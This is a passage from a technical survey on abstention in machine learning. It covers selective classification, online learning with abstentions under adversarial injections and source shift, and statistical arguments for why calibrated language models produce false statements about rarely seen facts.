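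In this example, the ideal reserve shrinks as the probability of the better label grows, so when that probability is above 2/3, the two rank inputs by confidence in the same order. More generally, no selector can beat Chow's rule with the true probabilities. A trained selector is therefore useful only if it learns a better ranking from limited data than softmax confidence provides.

### What separates real classifiers from the ideal

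Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a classifier falls short of an oracle that gives the same answers but ranks every right one above every wrong one. If the classifier is right on 80% of inputs, the oracle makes no errors up to 80% coverage, and at 90% coverage its accuracy is 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. They bound the shortfall by a sum of five terms, which account for label noise, a model that is too simple, ranking errors, the limited size of the test set, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data.

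The formula for the model's limits gives zero for a classifier that always answers "positive" when only 10% of labels are positive, so the bound fails in that case. The corrected formula compares the classifier's chance of being right on each input with that of the best possible answer. The experiments don't depend on this formula, because they measure the total shortfall directly.

On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot compared four scores across three network designs. They used softmax confidence as the baseline because a large 2023 study had found it hard to beat. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which also uses an extra abstention class, reduced the shortfall slightly. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, reduced it the most but takes about five times as much computation.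 The comparison didn't include SelectiveNet or Deep Gamblers.

They also trained a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. If this network predicts the errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can still improve. On CIFAR-10, none of the scores had much room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence had much room for improvement, but self-adaptive training and ensembles had little. On a collection of car photographs, only the ensembles had little room for improvement.

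A smaller experiment tested two versions of Gemma 3, an open-weight language model from Google, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The 12-billion-parameter version had an accuracy of 74.5% and an excess area of 0.082, compared with 59.6% and 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version. For the smaller version, the excess area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter the researchers classed as noisiest. They attribute the difference to label noise, but they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so some of the "noisy" questions may simply be hard.

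### Abstaining only when data are missing

Chow's rule abstains when an error is too likely, whether the reason is label noise or too little data. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose abstaining only for lack of data. They define the learner's regret as its loss minus the loss, on the same input, of an ideal predictor based on the true distribution. The learner abstains if its expected regret, given the data so far, is above a fixed penalty for abstaining.

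Franc and Paplham prove that this rule is optimal when an answer costs its regret and an abstention costs the fixed amount. The answer itself is the same as in ordinary Bayesian prediction. When every error has a loss of 1, the expected regret is

(average over hypotheses of the highest label probability) − (highest averaged label probability)

This distinguishes the two coins from the start of the theory. For a coin known to be fair, both terms are 1/2, so the expected regret is zero. If the probability of heads is instead uniform between 0 and 1, a predictor given this probability would call the more likely side and be right 3/4 of the time on average. The learner is right half the time, so its expected regret is 1/4. With a penalty of 0.1, Franc and Paplham's rule abstains on the unknown coin and guesses on the fair one.

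This rule is sensible if abstaining leads only to more data or a better-informed reader, since neither helps with pure noise. But if a wrong answer is harmful and the alternative is to do nothing, the rule is dangerous because it allows answers that are wrong half the time.

In a simulated test, Franc and Paplham drew random cubic curves, added noise that varied with the input, and averaged the results over 3,000 trials. Their rule had the lowest regret across coverages at every training size. A rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well with few examples, because most of the uncertainty then came from a lack of data. It fell behind with more examples, as noise came to make up most of the total. The result supports the theorem, but the setting was favorable because the learner knew the noise level and the distribution that generated the curves. For neural networks, averaging over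 hypotheses requires computationally demanding approximations, which Franc and Paplham leave to future work.

### Stopping partway through an answer

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers can abstain before it finishes. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the final answer is to be right. The model stops and abstains as soon as this probability falls below t, where abstaining earns t, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

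If the probabilities are exact, the expected reward is at least as high as from never abstaining or from deciding based on the question alone. But deciding at a fixed later point can be better, because a line of reasoning that looks unpromising may still lead to the right answer. Suppose t = 0.5 and the current probability of success is 0.4, but the next step will show for certain whether the answer will be right. Stopping now earns 0.5. Waiting one step earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, ignoring the extra computation.

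Davidov and colleagues also prove that their rule is optimal if the underlying model is optimal among all models that never abstain. This result has little bearing on real models, since such an optimal model would already answer every answerable question correctly.

To estimate the probability of success, they trained a small network on the language model's internal activations, using finished answers labeled right or wrong. They tested the method on two small models from 2024, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini solved 16% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 43% without abstention. The table shows each model's accuracy on the 10% of problems it answered when it abstained on the other 90%.

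| Model | Decision from the question alone | Decision at the 100th token | Decision at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The first two columns give the best of three competing methods. Deciding at every token saved 63–86% as much computation as deciding from the question alone when the models abstained on 10% of problems, and 92–95% as much when they abstained on 90%. The comparison doesn't include deciding after the whole answer, which would save no computation but could use all of the reasoning.

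If the user wants the model to abstain on a given share of problems, only the ranking of the estimates matters. A held-out set is enough to find the cut-off, and an increasing transformation of the estimates doesn't change which problems the model abstains on. The actual share of abstentions was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. If the user instead fixes the reward t, the estimates must be calibrated, and Davidov and colleagues found that the calibration could be improved.

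## Abstaining when data arrive in sequence or the source changes

A cut-off chosen on held-out questions keeps its guarantee only while new questions come from the same source. Some guarantees hold without a fixed source but need other assumptions. Most require that a single rule in the hypothesis class label both old and new inputs correctly, so the mix of inputs may change as long as each input's correct label stays the same.

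### One input at a time

In online learning, the learner trains while it predicts. In each round it receives an input, gives a label or abstains, and then sees the correct label. In the hardest version, an adversary picks every input after watching the learner's earlier responses. There is then no distribution to average over, so guarantees bound the number of mistakes and abstentions over the whole sequence.

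If the problem is realizable and the learner has to answer every time, the Littlestone dimension of the class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best deterministic learner to make. For thresholds on a line with 100 possible cut-offs, it is 6. A learner that answers with the majority of the remaining rules eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so after six mistakes only one rule is left. If the cut-off can be any number, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1, because the adversary can always choose an input between the largest known negative and the smallest known positive and reveal whichever label the learner didn't give.

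In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) forbid mistakes and count only abstentions. They had in mind agents whose choices determine what data they see. In their example, an agent repeatedly travels to the same place by one of three routes. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, fits a plausible formula to what it has observed, and predicts a cost of 14 for each of the others. It then takes the middle route forever, although the top one costs only 12. A learner that abstains whenever its observations don't determine the cost would flag the top route as unknown, which gives the agent a reason to try it.

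With a finite class and clean labels, such a learner can answer whenever all the remaining rules agree, as in zero-error learning from random samples. Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with N rules abstains at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. Ten patrons can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so a learner predicting fights abstains on at most 89 evenings.

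A learner has to abstain more often when its observations are noisy. The learner in *Knows What It Knows* abstains for 738 tosses of a coin before it reports the probability of heads to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. If it could observe the probability directly, it would have to abstain only once.

### Fewer abstentions for a few mistakes

In the earlier class where exactly one of 1,024 inputs is positive, allowing one mistake reduces the worst-case number of abstentions from 1,023 to zero. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) shows that allowing a few mistakes helps with every finite class.

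Suppose a learner has 100 rules and is permitted one mistake. For each input, it counts how many of the remaining rules give each label. If fewer than 10 rules give the minority label, it answers with the majority label, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least 10 rules, so the learner abstains at most nine times before the mistake. The mistake leaves at most nine rules, which the learner can narrow to one with at most eight more abstentions. The total is at most 17 abstentions, compared with 99 when no mistakes are permitted. In general, with N rules and k permitted mistakes, the learner needs at most (k + 1)·N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. For a million rules, this bound is 2,000 with one mistake and 300 with two.

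Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, when one has only a few eggs to break. As in the puzzle, the learner can do better by adjusting its cut-off of 10 as rules disappear. For the 100 thresholds, the best deterministic strategy gives these worst cases:

| Mistakes allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
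| Abstentions an adversary can force | 99 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The best number of mistakes to allow depends on the penalty. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer adds ten times as much shortfall as an abstention. Allowing one mistake then limits the total shortfall to 10 + 12 = 22, compared with 99 for allowing none and 26 for allowing two. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer adds only four times as much, and allowing two mistakes is best, with a total of 14.

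Counting the remaining rules can take exponential time, but some classes of rules allow faster methods. Suppose an alarm is connected to an unknown subset of n switches and sounds when at least one of them is on. If no switch already known to be connected is on, the learner abstains when exactly one undecided switch is on and answers "alarm" when two or more are. Each abstention settles one switch and each mistake rules out at least two, so a learner that makes M mistakes abstains at most n − 2M times. A learner that always answers may make n mistakes. If the penalty for an abstention is at most half the penalty for a mistake, this method halves the worst-case total penalty.

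*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) defines a dimension that measures this exchange for any class. For a given class and number k of permitted mistakes, the dimension is the number of abstentions an adversary can force. The second row of the table lists its values for the 100 thresholds.

They also consider labels that contradict the best rule up to l times. If the learner may make fewer than l mistakes, the adversary can use up its allowance with wrong labels and still have one in reserve. The learner then has to abstain forever, even if the class contains only one rule. If k is at least l + d, where d is the Littlestone dimension, the number of abstentions is at most

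(k + 1)·e^((2k+2)/(k+1−l−d))

With d = 6 and l = 2, this limit is about 590 million for eight permitted mistakes and about 740 for sixteen.

### Constant regret when abstentions have a price

Even when no rule is always right, a learner can try to do nearly as well as the best rule. In *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020) give the learner N experts, each of which predicts one of two labels in every round. An error has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of c < 1/2. The learner's regret is its expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. An adversary may choose all the experts' predictions and the outcomes.

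Without abstention, the best possible regret after T rounds grows as √(T ln N). With abstention, Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that

regret ≤ ln N/(2(1 − 2c)) = ln N/(4(t − 1/2))

This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds. With 100 experts, the regret is at most 4.6 at t = 0.75 and 115 at t = 0.51. The standard bound without abstention is 152 after 10,000 rounds and about 1,500 after a million.

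Their learner multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−η) each time that expert makes an error. If the experts who predict the label with more weight have a share p of the total, the learner abstains with probability 2(1 − p) and otherwise gives that label. With 70% of the weight on "positive," it abstains 60% of the time and answers "positive" 40% of the time.

To see why the regret stops growing, let r be the share of the weight on experts who are wrong in a given round. An ordinary learner follows an expert at random, in proportion to the weights, and has an expected loss of r. The abstaining learner has an expected loss of

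r − (1 − 2c)·min{r, 1 − r}

In the example with c = 0.25, the loss falls from 0.30 to 0.15 if "positive" is right, and from 0.70 to 0.55 if it is wrong.

The ordinary learner's regret has two parts. The first, (ln N)/η, arises once because the learner starts without knowing which expert is best. The second, about η·r(1 − r)/2, arises in every round because the learner spreads its weight over experts who disagree. Abstaining reduces regret by at least (1 − 2c)·r(1 − r) per round, which offsets the second part when η = 2(1 − 2c) and leaves only the first. The exact proof replaces the approximation with an inequality that holds in every round.

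This is the online counterpart of Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's fast rate for random samples, and both depend on comparing the learner with rules that never abstain. Neu and Zhivotovskiy also prove that no learner can improve the bound by more than a constant factor when c is between 1/4 and 1/2. The learner has to randomize, because otherwise an adversary can predict its answers and force a regret of at least cT/2. The learner also has to see the correct label after abstaining.

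For an infinite class, the Littlestone dimension replaces ln N, and the regret grows with the logarithm of T. This bound gives no guarantee for thresholds on a line, where the dimension is infinite.

### Unusual inputs in an ordinary stream

Assuming that an adversary controls every input is often too pessimistic. A doctor, for example, sees mostly ordinary patients and occasionally one whose symptoms fit nothing in her training. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues model such a stream in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). In each round, the adversary either lets through a random input from a fixed distribution, called a clean input, or inserts any input it likes. The labels are always correct, but the learner never finds out which inputs were inserted. Every mistake counts as an error, while an abstention counts only if the input was clean. The adversary can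 therefore insert any number of strange inputs without making the learner's errors grow in proportion.

Thresholds become easy to learn again. The learner answers only when the earlier labels determine the answer, so it makes no mistakes. It abstains in the remaining gap, which correctly labeled insertions can only narrow. By the earlier counting argument, the nth clean input therefore falls in this gap with probability at most 2/n. Over 10,000 clean inputs, the learner abstains on fewer than 19 on average.

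This strategy fails for classes with an infinite star number. Suppose the positives form up to two intervals on a line and the second interval is very rare. A learner that answers only when certain may have to abstain on every new input, because it might belong to the second interval. Goel and colleagues instead let the learner answer whenever the nearest earlier inputs on both sides have the same label. Each mistake reveals an unknown interval or an unknown gap between intervals, so with up to m intervals the learner makes at most m mistakes. The expected number of clean abstentions grows only as m ln T.

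For a general class of VC dimension d, the original method makes at most about d² ln T mistakes and abstains on about 6d clean inputs. It requires the learner to know the distribution of clean inputs, though not their labels. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the mistakes to order d ln T and the abstentions on clean inputs to at most two on average. Goel and colleagues had conjectured that this dependence on d was possible.

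Their method measures how much uncertainty remains. Let ρ_k be the probability that the remaining rules can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. The learner computes

Θ = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d

and checks what Θ would become after each possible label for the current input. If both values would stay above three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label that would leave Θ larger. If that answer is wrong, Θ falls by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never drops below 1, the learner makes at most d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes.

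The learner rarely abstains on clean inputs. Θ can stay large under both labels only if the current input can join many of the sets that the rules can label freely. For a random clean input, the average contribution from these larger sets is at most Θ/β, so the probability of abstaining is at most 2/β. With β = T = 10,000 and d = 10, the bounds are 320 mistakes and two abstentions on clean inputs. After a million rounds, the bound on mistakes rises only to 480.

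### When the learner doesn't know what is ordinary

Knowing the clean distribution exactly is a strong requirement. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that estimating the necessary quantities directly could take on the order of T^d samples. They prove that without this knowledge, a learner's mistakes and clean abstentions may total on the order of √T, even when the VC dimension is 1.

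The proof uses a tree in which each rule labels the points on one path from the root positive and all others negative. The 10,000 rounds are split into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are random children of the last known point on the path, which has 100 children, one of them positive. The adversary makes one randomly chosen block clean and inserts the inputs in all the others. The blocks look alike, so an abstention counts with probability 1/100. An answer about an unseen child is wrong with probability about 1/100. Whatever the learner does, its expected total of wrong answers and counted abstentions is therefore of order 10,000 × 1/100 = 100. If it knew the clean distribution, it would recognize the clean block and could abstain in the other 99 without the abstentions counting.

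The learner can't solve this by estimating the distribution from past inputs, because an adversary can insert the same input thousands of times and distort the frequencies. Blanchard and colleagues therefore count sets of past inputs whose labels the other examples leave open, without dividing by the number of inputs. Repetitions can't dilute this count. If the adversary fixes its insertions in advance, their learner can choose any α from 0 up to but not including 1 and achieve, up to constant factors,

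- mistakes: T^α
- expected clean abstentions: d·T^(1−α)

No learner can improve on this trade-off in general. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the previous bounds for all classes of finite VC dimension, with a rate of about T^(3/4) for both errors. The new balanced rate is √(dT).

For d = 1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the learner can aim for about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 clean abstentions, or for 100 mistakes and 10,000 clean abstentions. If a mistake is K times as bad as an abstention, the best target is about √(dT/K) mistakes, so when K grows by a factor of 100, the best target falls only by a factor of 10.

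An adversary that reacts to the learner is harder to handle, and the known guarantees need more structure than a finite VC dimension. Edelman and Goel gave the first one for linear rules with two features, in which the total grows roughly as T^(2/3). Blanchard and colleagues lower this to about √T for linear rules with any fixed number of features. Without abstention, an attacker who adds only correctly labeled examples can prevent reliable learning of linear rules in the plane, according to a 2021 result by Blum and co-authors that Edelman and Goel cite.

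### Wrong labels and missing labels

All these methods eliminate rules that contradict a label, so one wrong label can eliminate the right rule. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs and extends their approach to thresholds with random label noise. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows the adversary to choose the labels of all inputs, both clean and inserted.

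Montasser's learner uses brackets, which are pairs of rules that enclose another rule. For example, the cut-offs 0.40 and 0.41 form a bracket around the cut-off 0.405. A bracket labels an input when its two rules agree and abstains when they disagree, which in this example happens between 0.40 and 0.41. It therefore never mislabels an input that the enclosed rule labels correctly. The learner gives weights to many brackets, follows one at random in each round, and lowers the weights of those that make mistakes.

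The brackets must also rarely abstain on clean inputs, although the learner can't tell which inputs are clean. Montasser therefore uses only brackets that abstain on at most a fraction 1/(2n) of all n past inputs. That is less than one input, so these brackets abstain on none of the past inputs, including the clean ones. If enough of those inputs are clean, the brackets will probably abstain on few future clean inputs too.

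The learner's clean abstentions and its mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class can both grow as slowly as T^(2/3), up to logarithms and factors that depend on the class. The result covers linear rules and neural networks with threshold units, but not some classes of VC dimension 2, which need far too many brackets. Because the bound counts only mistakes beyond those of the best rule, if the adversary inserts 1,000 inputs with labels that no rule in the class can match, the learner may make 1,000 mistakes on them and still satisfy the bound.

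In practice an abstention may bring no label, for example if the clerk who reads a doubtful check never reports back. If the learner stores only the examples it answered, its own decisions shape its history, and the usual argument from random order no longer applies. When the labels are correct, Blanchard and colleagues avoid this problem by storing every input without its label and using labels only after mistakes, which the learner always sees. Montasser proves a guarantee for arbitrary labels too, using a stricter benchmark that counts the best rule's errors only on the rounds the learner answered. The mistakes in excess of this benchmark grow at the same rate as before, and the clean abstentions increase only by a term that grows as a power of ln T.

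### A new source of inputs

A learner may also train on one source and then label a batch of inputs from another. Suppose each possible rule labels the points inside some interval on a line positive and all other points negative. The training examples are all negative and lie between 0 and 0.5, while the new inputs all lie between 0.6 and 0.7. An interval that covers all the new inputs fits the training data, and so does one that covers none of them. If a coin toss decides which of the two is the true one, a learner that has to answer gets half of the new labels wrong on average. More training examples from the old source don't help, nor does seeing the new inputs without their labels. So no learner that always answers can guarantee a low error rate on arbitrary new inputs.

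If the learner may abstain, a useful guarantee also has to limit abstentions. It can't limit them on the new inputs, since all of these may be undecidable, as in the example. Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser proposed in 2020 to limit errors on the new inputs and abstentions on inputs from the old source. Their learner sees the unlabeled batch before it answers. For a realizable problem, the basic procedure is as follows:

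1. Choose a rule h that fits all the training labels.
2. Look for another rule that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and repeat the search on the remaining new inputs until it finds no such rule.

The true rule fits the training labels, so it is a candidate in the search. When the search ends, the answered inputs on which h disagrees with the true rule make up at most a share ε of the batch, so the error rate is at most ε. Each repetition removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε repetitions. The learner abstains only where h disagrees with another rule that fits the training labels. No training example lies in those regions, so they are probably rare in the old source. With n training examples and VC dimension d, the abstention rate on old inputs is at most about d/(εn), up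 to logarithmic factors. If ε is √(d/n), the bounds on the error rate and the abstention rate are both about √(d/n).

The learner can use the unlabeled inputs to decide where to abstain. Suppose 1,000 negative training examples lie evenly between 0 and 1. A tiny positive interval could be in any gap between them, so a zero-error learner would abstain on every new input. If 900 of 1,000 new inputs fall in one gap, a learner that uses the unlabeled inputs abstains there and answers elsewhere. It abstains on only about 0.1% of inputs from the old source, and a positive interval in any other gap would cause few errors because few new inputs fall there.

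Kalai and Kanade (2021) assigned a fixed loss c to every abstention, whether or not the input resembles the old ones. Their bound on the expected loss is the usual one for an unchanging source plus c times the statistical distance between the old and new sources. If 20% of the new inputs come from a region where the old source produces none, and the rest are distributed like the old inputs, the distance is 0.2. With c = 0.25, the change of source adds at most 0.05 to the bound, which equals the expected loss from abstaining on exactly the unfamiliar 20%.

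Both methods need the new inputs in advance. That suits a bank, which can collect a day's checks before its machine reads any of them, but a doctor can't wait for the next thousand patients before diagnosing the first. Goel and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for their online model, which handles inputs one at a time but, in its basic form, needs the correct label after each one.

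## Why a language model trained on true text still makes errors

The learners discussed so far trained on questions with marked answers. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict ordinary text that has no labels for true and false. Even if every statement in that text were true, a model that predicted it well would still produce some false statements. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the rate of false statements depends mainly on how many facts appear only once in the text.

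### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a training text contains 20 sentences that each give somebody's birthday. Eight are about Albert Einstein, five about Marie Curie and three about Isaac Newton. The other four are about four different people, each mentioned only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next such sentence is about somebody new is the share of sentences whose fact occurs only once, which is 4/20 here, or 20%.

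The denominator is the number of sentences, not the number of people. Four of the seven people (57%) appear only once, but the chance that the next sentence is about someone new is much lower than 57%, because that sentence may well be about Einstein again.

The estimate is very rough with 20 sentences but improves quickly with more. With a million sentences, a bound used in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) puts the estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of the true probability, with 95% confidence.

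### What a calibrated model does with unseen facts

Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model produces false statements at about the same rate, 20% in this example. Their result covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the text, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't cover inequalities like 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

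Calibration here is defined by grouping all possible statements by the probability that the model gives them. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as of real text. In the example, 20% of real sentences state facts that are absent from the training data. If the model gives all unseen statements the same small probability, calibration requires them to make up 20% of its output too. Because true and false unseen statements are equally probable under the model, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all of that 20% is false. A model that gave every possible statement the same probability would also be calibrated, but almost everything it wrote would be false.

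The simplest version of the theorem holds with 99% probability for a model trained on n documents:

rate of false statements ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300·(number of facts)/(number of falsehoods) − 7/√n

With a million documents and 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms come to 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points. A calibrated model that saw 20% of its facts only once must therefore produce at least 19% false statements. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher in general. For example, a model that repeats facts from its training text 80% of the time and produces a random unseen statement the other 20% is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of its statements are false.

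The proof assumes that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Birthdays don't fit the second assumption, because a person's birthday in the training text rules out the other 364 dates for that person, while any date is still possible for someone who doesn't appear in the text. The bound is also too loose for birthdays. With 364 falsehoods for every fact, the third term alone is 82%, so the right side of the bound is negative unless almost every fact appears only once.

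### From writing text to judging it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. It is the preprint of the article that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026. A model that rarely writes errors and is calibrated in a weak sense can also distinguish valid text from errors. When valid text cannot be distinguished from errors, a model calibrated in this sense must therefore write errors.

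Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error, both finite. Real text follows a distribution p, which never produces an error, and the model generates text from its own distribution p̂. To turn the model into a classifier, Kalai and colleagues call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They test this classifier on a mixture that is half real text and half errors drawn uniformly from E. The theorem is

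error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term measures miscalibration. If A is the set of texts that the classifier accepts, then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

which is the difference between how often the model writes such texts and how often they occur in real text.

Each error that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

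The classifier's only other mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. Suppose it rejects a share r of real text, which is r/2 of the mixture. By the definition of δ, the model must write rejected texts with a total probability of at least r − δ. Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones total at most |V|/|E|. The rest are errors, with a total probability of at least r − |V|/|E| − δ. Since r is twice the misclassification rate from rejected valid texts, adding the accepted errors gives the theorem.

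A single unseen birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the only valid text is the correct date and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct date, which makes up half of the mixture, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. Since δ is 0, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7253%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7260%.

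If the model answers questions, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. This version assumes that the training text consists of error-free dialogues and that users ask the same mix of questions as those dialogues contain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic but expect even more errors when they don't hold.

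### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −ln p̂(x) over real texts x. Suppose somebody multiplies the probability of every text in A by a factor s and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The cross-entropy changes by

−p(A)·ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)·p̂(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), which equals δ or −δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so the model isn't even at a local minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ if training works well.

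This argument uses the loss on the source of the text, not on the training sample. A model that had memorized its sample could have a low loss on that sample and still have a large δ. However, δ is easy to estimate by comparing how often the model's output and fresh real text fall in A. Requiring a small δ is also much weaker than requiring full calibration, because it concerns only one threshold.

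There is some evidence that pretrained models are calibrated. Both papers reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4, its 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, which would be hard to measure because a model can word the same fact in a vast number of ways.

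### The birthday case

To apply the general theorem to arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The training text gives this answer with a probability that can vary between questions, and otherwise contains an abstention, which also counts as valid. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. Abstentions are included in N but don't count as answers.

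If every question has the same number of wrong answers |E|, then with 99% probability

error rate ≥ (singleton rate) − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention. The main step in the proof, which Kalai and colleagues call the "key trick," is to imagine drawing the answers to all unseen questions only after training. This doesn't change any probabilities, because the model has no information about those answers. The trained classifier then has to separate a random right date from a random wrong one, so on average it misclassifies half of them. Twice this rate, added up over all unseen questions, is the probability that real text answers a question the model has never seen answered, which the singleton rate estimates.

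Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays. In 30% of them the response is "I don't know," 50% give a date that other examples repeat, and 20% give a date that appears nowhere else. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so 2/|E| is about 0.5 percentage points, and the sampling term is about 1.5 points. Subtracting both from 20% shows that a calibrated model must answer at least 18% of questions with a wrong date. With only a million examples, the sampling term would be about 12 points and the lower bound about 8%.

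Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that nearly matches the bound. It remembers every answer it has seen. For any other question, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks a random date. In the example, it abstains on about 30% of questions, recalls the right date for about 50% and guesses on about 20%. Only one guess in 365 is right, so its error rate over all questions is 19.9%. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 28%.

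The training text in this example is full of abstentions, but they reflect what the writers knew, so they don't prevent the model's errors. The author of an obituary knows the date of birth and writes it down. A model that imitates obituaries learns to state a date just as confidently, even for people absent from its training text.

The error rate also depends on the assumption that answers are completely random. If other clues narrowed each unseen birthday to two equally likely dates, a calibrated model that sampled its answers would be wrong on half of those questions instead of nearly all.

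### Capitals, spelling and counting

Most capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is negative. This removes the statistical reason for errors, though it doesn't guarantee correct answers. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get capitals wrong. The statistical reason for errors is also absent for spelling, because a model can learn spelling from other sentences even if it has never seen a particular one. A classifier based on the model can then distinguish "Greetings" from "Greatings," so the misclassification rate is low.

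The general theorem also applies to errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of," it sees only "out of" in both cases. It can't know whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, however much text it has read. With only one wrong response, |V|/|E| is 1 and the general bound is useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate one for questions with exactly one right response. For C choices it is

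error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × (lowest misclassification rate of any classifier of this kind)

Here C is 2 and the lowest misclassification rate is 1/2, so any trigram model is wrong at least half the time.

Letter counting may be a modern version of this problem. In ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted 2 or 3 Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It processes the word in chunks of several letters, which makes counting difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted 1.

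Invented references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, are harder to explain. Publications usually appear in several places, such as an author's web page and other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would. If so, training on more copies of each reference wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, but looking references up would.

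### Models that escape the bound

The theorem allows a model to avoid all errors by always abstaining. To see what happens to the terms of the bound, suppose that the training text always gives the right date, and that the model has learned the dates for 80% of questions but has no information about the rest.

| Response to the unseen 20% of questions | 2 × misclassification rate | Miscalibration δ | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate |
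|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | 20% | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| The same date for everybody | 20% | 19.9% | below 0 | 19.9% |
| "I don't know" | 20% | 20% | below 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" to these and all other questions | 100% | 100% | below 0 | 0 |

Both models that abstain avoid errors by writing "I don't know" more often than the training text does, which makes them miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. The model that gives everybody the same date is almost as miscalibrated as the one that abstains only on unseen questions, but it makes as many errors as the random guesser. A model must therefore be miscalibrated to avoid these errors, but being miscalibrated doesn't ensure that it avoids them.

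A model could also avoid errors by only copying sentences from its training text. It would never state the new facts that make up 20% of real text, so by Kalai and Vempala's measure its miscalibration would be at least 20%.

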